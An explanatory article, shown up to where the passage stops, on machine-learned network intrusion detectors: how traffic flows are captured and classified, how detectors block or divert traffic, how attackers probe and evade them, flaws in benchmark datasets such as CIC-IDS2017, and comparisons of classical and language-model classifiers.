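# Learned classifiers that detect and divert malicious network traffic, and attackers who probe them

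## How network traffic is captured, classified and diverted

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) inspects network traffic and flags what looks malicious. Some only notify staff, while others block suspect traffic, slow it down, or divert it, meaning they send it somewhere other than its intended destination. Early systems used rules that experts wrote by hand, whereas a learned detector fits its decision rule to data. It computes a score for each connection or address and acts when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. Operators use such detectors against password guessing, scanning, the spread of malware, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until its real users cannot reach it. Anyone on the internet can send traffic to a public server and see what comes back, so an attacker can probe the detector and change the attack until some version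 gets through.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it unfinished, saying that the comments it had received no longer fitted current technologies and threats. The handbook's description of how sensors and responses work still holds, but its remarks on accuracy apply to the products of its time.

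### Packets, flows and features

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets. A packet has a header, which holds fields such as the sender's and receiver's addresses, and usually a payload, which holds the content. Most traffic uses one of two transport protocols, TCP or UDP. TCP opens a connection with a short exchange of packets and resends any that go missing, while UDP does neither. Both add port numbers to the header to identify the program at each end. A web server normally listens on port 443 and a remote-login server on port 22.

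Capturing every packet whole gives an analyst the most to work with. On links of up to 100 gigabits per second, however, it takes expensive hardware and a great deal of storage, as Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues point out in *Flow Monitoring Explained*. Operators of large networks therefore work mostly with flows. A flow is the packets that two endpoints exchange over one connection or time window, summarised as one record. The internet standard for exporting such records, *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), defines a flow more loosely as any set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. These properties are traditionally the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol, together called the "5-tuple". A 5-tuple identifies one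 direction of a conversation, so under the standard a web request and its response are two flows until software pairs them.

A router or a dedicated probe reads packets off the link and timestamps them. A metering process groups them by 5-tuple and keeps running totals of packets and bytes for each flow. When a flow appears to have ended, the device exports its record to a collector, which stores it for analysis. Hofstede and colleagues put the volume of flow data at about 1/2000 of the original traffic, which would reduce their own test trace, 2.1 terabytes from a day of traffic at a Dutch university, to roughly a gigabyte. A traditional flow record leaves out packet contents because it draws only on headers. This matters less when traffic is encrypted, since a NIDS cannot read an encrypted payload unless it sits at a point where the traffic has already been decrypted.

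Busy routers often count only a sample of the packets. Zseby and colleagues, in the internet standard on packet selection, say the aim is to select a representative subset from which to estimate the properties of all the traffic. Sampling estimates totals well but often misses small flows. If a router keeps one packet in 1,000 at random, a flow of *k* packets leaves at least one packet in the sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1000)^*k*, which is about 1% for a login attempt of ten packets and 63% for a download of a thousand. A flood of ten million packets leaves about ten thousand, which is plenty. Sampling also ruins most timing measurements, because consecutive packets in the sample were rarely consecutive on the wire.

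A classifier's features are the numbers it takes as input. Software can compute the duration, the packets and bytes in each direction, the mean packet size and the packets per second from a single flow. Full packet capture adds the gaps between packets and the sizes of the first few. Other features require many records, such as the number of machines that one source contacted in the past minute, or the share of UDP in the traffic to one address. An attacker can change some of these at will, by padding packets, waiting longer between them or spreading the attack over more connections, but has much less influence on the size of the server's replies and none on what other users send.

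### Signatures, anomalies and classifiers

The oldest method is signature matching, which compares traffic with a list of known bad patterns. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature for that name catches every copy but misses the same malware once its author renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signatures rarely raise false alarms, but they miss attacks that nobody has yet described.

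An anomaly detection system observes a network for a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks, builds a profile of normal behaviour, and flags large departures from it. The profile might record that web traffic takes up 13% of bandwidth during working hours, so that a much higher share triggers an alert. Because the profile does not depend on examples of attacks, the system can catch new ones. It also flags harmless activity that did not occur during training, such as a large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month. A fixed profile becomes outdated as the network changes, but one that updates itself can come to treat an attack as normal if the attack grows slowly enough. Scarfone and Mell add that analysts often cannot work out why a particular alert fired.

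Supervised classification trains on flows labelled "benign" or "attack" and fits a rule that separates the two. The rule can recognise a variant of a known attack without an exact match, but it depends on correct labels and may fail on an attack unlike any of the labelled examples. A deep neural network also learns its features from rawer input, so an expert does not need to design them. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that machine learning outperforms traditional methods in various settings, but add that the studies behind such claims are hard to compare because they use different datasets, metrics and set-ups.

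Anomaly detectors with a fitted profile and supervised classifiers are both learned detectors. Commercial products usually combine several detection methods, including checks that a conversation follows its protocol's rules. Those checks don't catch a flood in which every request is valid.

### One flow from the wire to a verdict

In a hypothetical attack, a machine on the internet is guessing passwords on a company's remote-login server. One attempt takes 22 packets and 4,100 bytes over 1.9 seconds. A device at the edge of the company's network copies the packets, groups them by their 5-tuples, and exports two records when the connection closes. The collector pairs the records and computes the features: destination port 22, a mean packet size of 186 bytes, about 12 packets per second, and, from other records, 140 similar connections from the same source in the past minute.

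The classifier turns this list of numbers, *x*, into a score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, computes the score as *s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Here the large number of recent connections raises the score to, say, 0.97. This exceeds the operator's threshold of 0.90, so the system acts, perhaps by raising an alert and adding a firewall rule against the source address.

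The decision boundary is the set of points where the score equals the threshold, and a probing attacker wants to locate it. Raising the threshold lets more attacks through, while lowering it flags more harmless traffic. Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a system that flags everything catches every attack but also flags all harmless traffic.

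### In the line of traffic or beside it

Packets must pass through an inline detector to reach their destination, while a passive detector examines copies from a switch port that mirrors traffic or from a tap on the cable. An inline detector can stop an attack while it happens, but if it cannot keep up with the traffic, it delays or drops everyone's packets. Scarfone and Mell advise buying inline sensors that recognise overload and then either let some traffic through with little or no analysis or discard low-priority traffic. An overloaded passive detector does not disrupt connections, but it misses packets and therefore some attacks.

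The two placements also differ in timing. An inline detector has to decide from the first few packets, before most features of the whole flow can be computed. A detector that uses flow records has to wait, because the router exports a record only after the flow ends. According to Scarfone and Mell, the records may also be sent in batches, at intervals from a minute to half an hour. The verdict can therefore affect only later traffic from the same source or to the same target, and a fast attack may already have done its damage.

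### The actions, and what the sender can observe

Attackers probe a detector by sending test traffic and inferring the detector's verdict from what happens to that traffic. How well this works depends on how the system acts on the verdict.

An alert does not affect the traffic itself, so the server answers a flagged flow as it would any other and the sender learns nothing at the time. If an analyst blocks the sender's address the next morning, the sender learns that something in the past day looked malicious, but not which of perhaps thousands of flows it was.

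Dropping traffic reveals much more to the sender, who gets no reply, resends, and eventually times out. One missing reply could also mean a lost packet or a dead server, but a prober can repeat the test alongside an obviously harmless flow and compare the results to learn whether the classifier blocked the test flow. Some systems instead reject traffic with an explicit error or a TCP reset, so the sender learns at once that it was refused. Passive detectors can also send each endpoint a reset forged to look as if it came from the other, though these resets often arrive too late and do not work for UDP. Scarfone and Mell warn that an attacker can sometimes identify the product by noting which scan patterns trigger a response and which values appear in the header fields.

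Many systems extend the block to the sender's whole address. This slows probing, because each address yields only one positive verdict before it is blocked, but a prober with many addresses can switch to another. It also lets an attacker get someone else blocked if the detector reacts to UDP packets, whose source addresses are easy to forge. Any reply to a forged packet goes to the forged address, however, so the prober has to judge the effect in some other way, for example by checking from elsewhere whether the service still works.

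Rate limiting caps the bandwidth available to a source, a protocol or a flow. The sender sees lower throughput and more packet loss, which ordinary congestion also causes. Distinguishing rate limiting from congestion takes longer measurements, but a steady throughput ceiling strongly suggests rate limiting.

In blackholing, the operator of a flooded target asks neighbouring networks to drop all traffic to the address under attack. This protects the rest of the network but takes the target offline for everyone whose traffic crosses those neighbours, including legitimate users. The attacker finds the target unreachable and may find the request in public archives of routing announcements. Because blackholing drops good and bad packets alike, the attacker can't learn from it how a classifier rates any single flow. They can still find out roughly how much traffic triggers blackholing by raising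 the volume step by step.

To spare legitimate users, an operator can divert traffic to a scrubbing centre, which removes attack flows and returns the rest. The diversion can use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which networks announce which address ranges they can reach. Routers prefer the most specific announcement, so if the scrubbing provider announces a narrower range that contains the target, traffic from the whole internet flows to the provider, which forwards the clean part through a tunnel or a private link. The operator can instead use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses, and change the site's entry to point to the provider. This change takes effect only as old entries expire from caches, and an attacker who noted the original address can keep sending traffic to it unless the operator blocks direct access. Learned systems such as Xatu and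 IXP Scrubber detect distributed denial-of-service attacks, the kind that scrubbing centres handle.

Both kinds of diversion are easy to notice. After a BGP change, the sender can trace a new path to the target, measure a different delay, or look up the announcement in a public archive. After a DNS change, an ordinary lookup returns the new address. These signs show the sender that the target as a whole is now under protection. Verdicts on particular flows come only from the filtering inside the centre, where a dropped flow is as visible as it would be anywhere else. Some customers route their traffic through a centre permanently, so the path doesn't reveal whether there was an alarm. When a flood exceeds the capacity of the scrubbing equipment, a provider can divert only the heaviest senders, and a change of path then indicates which senders were flagged.

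Flagged traffic can also be sent to a decoy, or honeypot, which is a system with no legitimate users, built for attackers to attack and defenders to watch. The sender keeps getting answers, so a flagged probe looks like a successful one. A prober who takes an answer as proof that the detector passed the flow will draw the wrong conclusion from every such probe. The diversion stays hidden only as long as the decoy resembles the real system in its delays, software and contents. Moving a TCP connection already in progress is difficult because the decoy would need to continue from the connection's existing history, so it is simpler to redirect the sender's next connection.

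### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a network carries 1 billion flows a day and 1 in 100,000 of them is malicious, or 10,000 in total. If a detector catches 95% of the malicious flows and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags 0.1% of the benign flows, it raises 9,500 true alarms and 999,990 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, although the detector classifies about 99.9% of all flows correctly.

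If *p* is the malicious share of the traffic, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*). Improving detection from 95% to 100% raises that share here from 0.94% to 0.99%. Keeping detection at 95% but cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises it to nearly 9%. For half the alarms to be real at that detection rate, there must be as many false alarms as real ones, 9,500 of each. That requires a false positive rate of 9,500 / 999,990,000, or about 0.00095%, roughly a hundredth of the original 0.1%.

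Axelsson made this argument about computer logs in 1999. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real if the system catches all the intrusion records, and 58% are real if it catches 70% of them. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real. He expected that if so few alarms were real, the person on duty would learn to ignore them all. His frequencies were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and so are those in the billion-flow example. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, return to his calculation and conclude that researchers should study false positives as closely as true ones.

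False alarms are much less of a problem when detecting floods than when detecting rare intrusions. During a flood, malicious flows may make up half of those reaching the target. With the same 95% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate, more than 99.8% of the alarms for that address are then real. False alarms also tend to cluster. A single new application may cause thousands, which an administrator can silence with one exception. Neither point helps much in detecting an intruder who sends only a few ordinary-looking flows.

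The harm done by false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If analysts review the alerts, benign users notice nothing. At a minute each, a million alerts would occupy some 2,000 analysts for an eight-hour shift, so in practice software groups and ranks them and people look at the top of the list. When the system acts automatically, each error affects someone's connection. If it drops flagged flows, a million legitimate connections fail every day. If it sends them to a scrubbing centre, most still get through, but they are delayed and use capacity that the centre may need for a real attack. If it diverts them to a decoy, customers reach a fake service. Scarfone and Mell observed that most organisations with flow-based anomaly detection used automatic prevention sparingly or not at all, because they feared that blocking one false positive could cause major disruption. For this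 reason, many sensors have a simulation mode that logs what the system would have blocked and lets everything through.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness from outside by sending traffic that triggers many alerts while running the real attack, hoping that nobody notices the real attack's alert among the others. Scarfone and Mell call this blinding.

### Attacks on the detector itself

Evasion means changing malicious traffic at decision time so that the detector passes it, without breaking the attack. Against signatures, an attacker might encode text in a way that the target server can decode but the detector cannot. Against a learned detector, the attacker might pad packets, add delays or split one connection into several until the classifier labels the traffic benign. Changes that are possible in feature space, the numbers that go into the classifier, may be impossible in problem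 space, the real packets that an attacker must send. For example, an attacker can rarely lower "bytes per packet" alone, because changing the size of real packets also changes totals, rates and often timing. Some combinations of feature values correspond to no possible traffic.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker inserts data into the training set so that the detector learns a wrong rule. Detectors that update themselves on recent traffic are the obvious target, because an attacker can begin with a little malicious activity and increase it so gradually that each day's level looks normal compared with the previous days. The same damage can occur unintentionally if an intruder is already active in the network while the system builds its first profile. Scarfone and Mell call this accidental inclusion of malicious activity a common problem.

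In model copying, an attacker builds a surrogate of a detector they cannot inspect. They send many varied test flows, record whether each one passed, and train a classifier on the results. They can then test thousands of modifications privately on the surrogate and send only the promising ones to the real network. The surrogate's accuracy depends on the verdicts used to train it. Silent alerts give the attacker no verdicts, late blocks give unclear ones, and decoys give false ones. An evasion that works on the surrogate may still fail against the original if their decision boundaries differ.

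Attackers also differ in what they know at the start. A white-box attacker has the model, including its features and weights, as an insider or someone who has taken apart a commercial product might. A black-box attacker can only send traffic and watch what happens. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the detector uses but not how it weighs them. Formal models of the attacker also specify how many probes the attacker can send. The usual black-box setting in machine learning assumes that every query returns an answer, often with a score, but someone probing a network never gets the score and may not even get the verdict. Adaptive attackers are the hardest test because they know which defence is in place and design the attack against it. Ennaji and colleagues found that research on network intrusion detection had only partly addressed them.

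## Laboratory tests of accuracy and speed

Developers usually test a learned detector on a public dataset of recorded, labeled traffic flows. They shuffle the flows, train the detector on 70 or 75% of them, and report how well it labels the rest. Scores near 99% are common.

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most used of these datasets, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days in a test network. Software agents imitated people browsing the web and sending e-mail, while the researchers ran attack tools at set times. The institute's program CICFlowMeter turned the packets into about 2.8 million flows, each with about 80 features. A larger sequel, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, used about 450 machines, and *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (2024)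 counts it among the field's primary benchmarks. UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales in Canberra, contains nine types of attack. Researchers who launch the attacks themselves know which machine attacked and when, so they can label millions of flows without looking at them.

The usual score is F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision, *P*, is the share of alarms that are real and recall, *R*, is the detection rate. F1 is high only if both are high. Because attacks are far more common in test sets than on real networks, a classifier with a high F1 can still raise mostly false alarms on a live network.

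### Kitsune step by step

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes an anomaly detector that processes each packet once, then discards it, and is small enough to run on a cheap router.

When a packet arrives, Kitsune updates running statistics on the traffic from the same sender, between the same two addresses, and between the same two ports. For each series of values, such as packet sizes, it keeps only a weight *w*, a sum *LS* and a sum of squares *SS*, because storing all recent packets would take too much memory. If *t* seconds have passed since the last packet, it multiplies all three by 2^(−λ*t*), so that old packets count for less, and then adds 1, *x* and *x*² for the new value *x*. The mean is *LS*/*w* and the variance is *SS*/*w* − (*LS*/*w*)². With λ = 1, a 100-byte packet followed a second later by a 500-byte packet gives *w* = 1.5 and *LS* = 550, so the mean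 is about 367 bytes, compared with an ordinary average of 300.

Kitsune does this at five decay rates, which cover periods from roughly the last 100 milliseconds to the last minute. Each rate yields 23 statistics, including packet counts, the variation in the gaps between packets, and the correlation between the two directions of a conversation, for a total of 115 features per packet. These features supply context that a single packet lacks, such as whether a request to open a connection is harmless on its own or part of a flood of millions.

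Kitsune next sorts the 115 features into small groups. During the first part of training, it measures how strongly each pair of features correlates, then clusters the features so that no group exceeds a user-set size *m*. Each group goes to its own autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The middle layer has only three quarters as many neurons as the input, so the network cannot just copy the numbers and has to learn how they normally relate to one another. It reproduces familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The reconstruction error is √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)² / *n*), where *x*ᵢ is one of the *n* inputs and *x*ᵢ′ is its reconstruction.

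A final autoencoder takes the errors of all the small ones as its input and learns which combinations occur in normal traffic. If two groups of features usually have high errors together, a high error in only one of them is suspicious. The final autoencoder's reconstruction error is the packet's score. The simplest threshold is the highest training score multiplied by a safety factor. Users can also fit a statistical distribution to the training scores and flag scores that are very unlikely under it.

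Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a working network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine household devices, one of which they infected with Mirai, malware that takes over such devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. They ran nine attacks, including a wiretap that left the packets intact and was detectable only from their timing. They trained each detector on the first million packets of a recording, between 8 and 52 minutes of traffic, and had it score the rest. Kitsune did better than two other detectors that also process packets one at a time. On six of the nine attacks, it had a lower equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks are equally frequent) than a Gaussian mixture model that could go over the whole dataset many times.

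The researchers chose the threshold for these results afterwards, so that exactly 0.1% of the benign packets, or none, would trigger an alarm, whereas an operator has to choose it beforehand. Even at 0.1%, a detector that scores every packet from eight cameras, each sending about 300 packets per second, would produce two or three false alarms a second, or some 200,000 a day before any grouping. Cameras also send unusually regular traffic. Liu and Patras, in *NetSentry* (2022), point out that researchers rarely ask whether an autoencoder can reconstruct the mixed traffic of many applications. Kitsune's designers acknowledge the risk that an intruder is already active during training.

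The choice of baseline matters too. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, re-examined the Mirai recording and found that simply flagging time windows with an unusual number of packets detected the infection better than Kitsune. Kitsune's complexity may still be justified for detecting the wiretap, where the number of packets hardly changes, but the Mirai result does not show this.

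### Why a high score may not carry over

*Outside the Closed World*, by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), explains why machine learning is hard to apply to intrusion detection. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, such as handwritten letters or books a customer may like, but an intrusion detector also has to find attacks that nobody has recorded yet. Anomaly detection needs no recorded attacks, but it assumes that the training data cover all normal traffic, which varies enormously even within one network. Unusual traffic is not necessarily malicious, so an analyst has to work out whether each alert is an attack. Errors also do more harm than in book recommendation, where a bad suggestion is harmless. Sommer and Paxson recommended using machine learning on narrow targets, with a clear understanding of why a detector works.

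Errors in a public dataset make a good score on it less informative. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, checked CIC-IDS2017 against its raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that grouped those packets into flows. They found that CICFlowMeter closes a TCP flow at the first packet with a FIN flag, although that flag signals only that one side has finished sending. The other side's closing packets then become a separate flow, usually of two packets, with the same label as the original. These extra flows make up 25.9% of the dataset.

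The labels are also flawed. A flow counts as an attack if it passed between the attacking machine and its victim during the announced time, whatever it contained. After Engelen and colleagues separated out attempts in which the attacker sent no data, only 151 of 1,507 flows remained in the "web brute force" class. Only 27 of 652 remained in the class for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. The tool behind the largest denial-of-service class was also faulty. It should have kept the server's connections open for about two minutes, but it signalled the server to close them at once.

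A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.99 on the original data, after the researchers repaired the flows, and after they corrected the labels. Accuracy hardly changes with the results for small classes because benign traffic and a few large attack classes dominate the average. For traffic between infected machines and their controller, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.99 after these corrections. The controller had refused about two connections in three, so the classifier had learned to recognise this class by the reset packets of failed connections. The classifier scored zero on the corrected data for the twelve flows of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form.

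The corrections mostly raised the detectors' scores, so the errors had made the original scores unreliable in both directions, not simply too high. Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, identified further flaws in labelling and packet capture. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) lists mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic among them. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* extended the audit to the 2018 sequel, and Liu and Patras found that two of that dataset's attack classes, FTP password guessing and a slow denial-of-service attack, contain only packets that open or reset connections. Several repaired versions now exist, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists three, so two papers that both report results on "CIC-IDS2017" may have used different data.

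Corrected datasets can still contain many duplicate flows. The corrected dataset of Engelen and colleagues has 159,023 port-scan flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* also starts from a corrected release, but removing exact duplicates and flows with contradictory labels leaves only 7,695 port-scan flows. If a researcher shuffles and splits the data without this step, many test flows are exact copies of training flows. The same cleaning leaves 104 web-attack flows, 32 of them for testing, so one error changes the detection rate for that class by about three percentage points.

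Arp and colleagues catalogue ten such mistakes in security research, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the catalogue before designing an experiment. Sampling bias means that the data do not represent the real problem, and label inaccuracy means that the labels are wrong. CIC-IDS2017 has both problems. Data snooping means that information from the test set gets into training, for example through duplicates. Biased parameter selection includes choosing a threshold on the test data. Researchers can also compare their classifier with weak competitors, report a measure that hides failures, neglect the base rate, test only in the laboratory, or assume that attackers never adapt.

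The remaining mistake, reliance on spurious correlations, is hard to notice from scores alone. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) gives an example from the UNSW-NB15 dataset. Every packet carries a time-to-live counter. The sender's operating system commonly starts it at 64, 128 or 255, and each router lowers it by one. Different machines generated the benign and malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15, so a classifier can separate the two by using the counter to identify which machine sent a flow, without learning anything about attacks.

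### Pre-trained models for encrypted traffic

Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Encrypted traffic contains many shortcuts because a classifier can use only headers, sizes and timing. Recent models first learn to fill in missing pieces of a large amount of unlabelled traffic, then train on a smaller labelled set for a particular task, such as identifying the application behind a connection. Researchers hope the first stage teaches the models properties of traffic that hold on any network.

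Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, re-examined two of these models, YaTC and NetMamba. When they replaced the IP addresses with zeros in the test data only, performance fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, but when they also zeroed the addresses during training, the models recovered almost all of the loss. Most of the drop therefore came from giving the models an input they had not seen in training, and the other bytes held enough information to label the same dataset nearly as well.

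That information may itself be a shortcut. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes how the timestamps that many computers add to TCP packets can identify a mobile application within one dataset because of how the dataset was recorded. The cue disappears when a device randomises its timestamps or switches them off. Yu and colleagues also examine overlap between training and test sets. If both contain packets from the same connection, a model can recognise the connection without having learned anything about the application. Zeroing addresses in training and testing removes one shortcut, but a good score afterwards still comes from the same collection of recordings.

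### Moving a detector to another network

Training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another is a more direct check. Liu and Patras did this with CIC-IDS2017 and its sequel and found that existing detectors performed worse on the unfamiliar network. Their own system improved F1 by at least 33% over those detectors. They achieved this partly by varying features of the training attacks that should not matter, because attacks from one tool with one configuration look too much alike. But the two datasets come from the same institute and contain similar attacks and similar simulated users, so the change of network was fairly mild.

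Classifiers can lose accuracy when they face new attacks. Atif and Ali report that Bui, Boffa and colleagues compared language models with more than 50 classical configurations in 2024. On an ordinary split of the data, the fine-tuned language model BERT beat the best classical method by about five percentage points of weighted accuracy. On a split by time, which put new attacks in the test set, BERT fell from 98% to 79% in its best configuration, and every other model also did worse. Mistral-7B, a much larger language model, did no better than BERT.

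A September 2026 study by Atif and Ali compares a classical method, XGBoost, with a language model, RoBERTa, on an unfamiliar network and against attempts to evade detection. XGBoost adds up the outputs of decision trees, 100 in this study. RoBERTa is a relative of BERT, and Atif and Ali added trainable weights to it that made up about 0.8% of the total. Because RoBERTa reads text, they wrote out each flow as a line of feature names and values, while XGBoost received only the numbers. Both models classified each flow as benign or an attack.

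The data were versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that share one list of 43 flow features. Atif and Ali drew 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack flows from each and removed ports and other identifiers of individual connections. They also checked how well each remaining feature predicted the label alone, and built three versions of the feature set:

| Features removed | Features left | F1 on the same network | F1 after moving from UNSW to CIC |
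|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Also packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Also TCP flags and window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 |

XGBoost's score on its own network is nearly the same in all three rows, but its score on the other network ranges from useless to moderate. Testing only on its own network could not have shown which feature set would work on the other. Removing packet lengths even made transfer worse. Atif and Ali suggest that packet lengths carried useful information along with the shortcut, but did not verify this.

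They used the 29-feature version for all the comparisons between models because it did best on the target network. An operator who installs a detector on a new network has no labelled attacks there to base that choice on, so the 0.812 result depends on hindsight. They also based the choice on XGBoost's scores alone, which may have favoured XGBoost over RoBERTa.

| Test | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost false positive rate | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa false positive rate |
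|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, same network | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.994 | 0.8% |
| Train on UNSW, test on CIC | 0.812 | 27% | 0.658 | 78% |
| Train on CIC, test on UNSW | 0.073 | 3% | 0.060 | 2% |
| Evasion on UNSW, strength 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.6% | 0.968 | 0.8% |
| Evasion on UNSW, strength 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.6% | 0.945 | 0.8% |

(The false positive rates in the third row follow from the recall and balanced accuracy that Atif and Ali report.)

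The two models perform equally well when trained and tested on the same network. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC, each catches 87% of the attacks, but RoBERTa also flags 78% of the benign flows. Its F1 of 0.658 is slightly below the 0.667 that a program would score on this balanced test by calling every flow an attack. XGBoost does much better but still flags more than a quarter of the benign traffic, which is too much for a system that blocks or diverts traffic automatically. When trained on CIC and tested on UNSW-NB15, both models miss more than 96% of the attacks. Atif and Ali tentatively suggest that the CIC attacks are mostly high-volume, such as floods and mass password guessing, so a model trained on them learns to look for volume and misses the quieter attacks in UNSW-NB15. They recorded only "benign" or "attack" for each flow, so they could not check which types of attack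 the models missed.

The evasion test moved each attack flow part of the way towards the average benign flow. The altered flow was (1 − ε)*x* + εμ, where *x* is the attack's list of features, μ is the benign average and ε is the strength of the change. Impossible values, such as fractions of a packet, were then corrected, and six features, such as the protocol, were left unchanged. XGBoost lost more than a third of its F1 at a strength of 0.2 and partly recovered at 0.4. Decision trees can behave this way because they compare features with fixed cut-offs. A small change can push a flow across one cut-off, and a larger change can push it across another that reverses the effect. RoBERTa's F1 stayed above 0.88 at every strength up to 0.7.

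This is a weak basis for choosing RoBERTa against a real attacker. Some of the altered flows may be impossible to send, which would make the test too hard. The test is also too easy in one respect, because the flows are altered in one fixed direction regardless of either model's classifications, whereas an adaptive attacker would search for whatever change works. The false positive rates in the last two rows stay the same because the benign flows were not altered. RoBERTa's figures also come from a single training run, and Atif and Ali used 4,000 flows of the test data to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

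### Speed on servers and switches

A detector needs enough throughput to keep up with the traffic and low enough latency for its verdicts to be useful. Kitsune's division into small autoencoders mainly helps throughput, since many small networks need fewer multiplications than one large one. Mirsky and colleagues measured its speed on one processor core with 198 features. With a single autoencoder in the first layer, a Raspberry Pi (a very cheap computer) handled about 1,000 packets per second and a desktop PC about 7,500. With 35 small ones, the figures rose to 5,400 and 37,300, or about 0.19 and 0.03 milliseconds per packet. Conference slides by Mirsky (2018) give rates nearly four times as high, about 20,000 and 140,000 packets per second.

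Increasing speed can reduce accuracy. Mirsky and colleagues advise users who care most about detection to choose either one feature per autoencoder or a single autoencoder for all features, and those who need speed to choose an autoencoder size in between. Even the Pi could handle the traffic from the eight cameras, but a link that carries 10 gigabits per second in 800-byte packets delivers almost 1.6 million packets per second, which would take about 42 of the PC cores in the paper's test. One megabyte of memory holds the statistics for roughly 1,000 pairs of communicating machines, and an attacker can fill the memory by sending packets with random source addresses. Mirsky and colleagues recommend setting a fixed limit and regularly deleting old entries.

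The speed gap between classical methods and language models is much wider. Atif and Ali measured about a million flows per second for XGBoost and a few hundred at most for RoBERTa, a factor of about 5,800. RoBERTa's figure includes the time to convert flows to text, while XGBoost's excludes the time to compute features. A network with a billion flows a day averages about 11,600 per second. One copy of XGBoost could score them all, but RoBERTa would need roughly a hundred copies on the same hardware, and more for busy hours. The two models are equally accurate on a familiar network, so RoBERTa's extra computation brings no benefit there.

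Whisper, a detector from 2021, saves work by treating traffic as a signal. It turns each packet's size, protocol and preceding gap into a number and applies a Fourier transform to the sequence of numbers *x*₀, …, *x*_(N−1):

*X*ₖ = Σ *x*ₙ e^(−2πi*kn*/*N*)

The power |*X*ₖ|² measures how strongly the sequence repeats every *N*/*k* packets. A tool that alternates small and large packets produces a peak at a period of two packets, wherever in the sequence the pattern begins. During training, Whisper groups the power patterns of benign traffic into clusters, and it then scores new traffic by its distance from the nearest cluster. A fast Fourier transform needs on the order of *N* log *N* operations, far fewer than a large neural network. The design is also meant to make evasion harder, because harmless packets that an attacker mixes in add power at other frequencies but don't necessarily remove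 the peak.

Some researchers put the classifier inside a programmable switch, a network device whose packet processing users can rewrite. Each packet already passes through a fixed series of table lookups and simple integer operations, so classifying it adds almost no delay, and the switch can classify at the full speed of its links. Decision trees suit this hardware because each comparison with a cut-off becomes a table lookup, but neural networks suit it poorly because such switches typically lack general multiplication and division.

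A model that runs on a switch has to be cruder. A rule such as "mean packet size below 200 bytes" requires a division, which a switch can avoid by comparing the total bytes with 200 times the packet count. If the hardware can multiply only by powers of two, the cut-off may have to become 128 or 256. With a cut-off of 128, the rule would miss the password-guessing flow from the earlier example, which has a mean of 186 bytes. Kitsune's statistics for a million pairs of machines would take about a gigabyte, far more than the fast memory on a switch's chip, so a switch has to keep fewer features or track fewer flows. The loss of accuracy depends on the traffic. Coarse rounding is less likely to hide a flood that stands out by volume than an intruder whose flows differ from normal ones by a few bytes. A switch can also decide only the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a server, which then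 handles a small part of the traffic.

### Verdicts that come too late

A fast detector still diverts traffic late if it has to wait for its input, as one that works from flow records does. Let *T* be the time from a flow's first packet until the diversion takes effect, including the wait for features, the computation and the change of route. If the flow sends at a steady rate for *d* seconds, the share of its traffic that can be diverted is 1 − *T*/*d*, or zero if *T* is greater than *d*.

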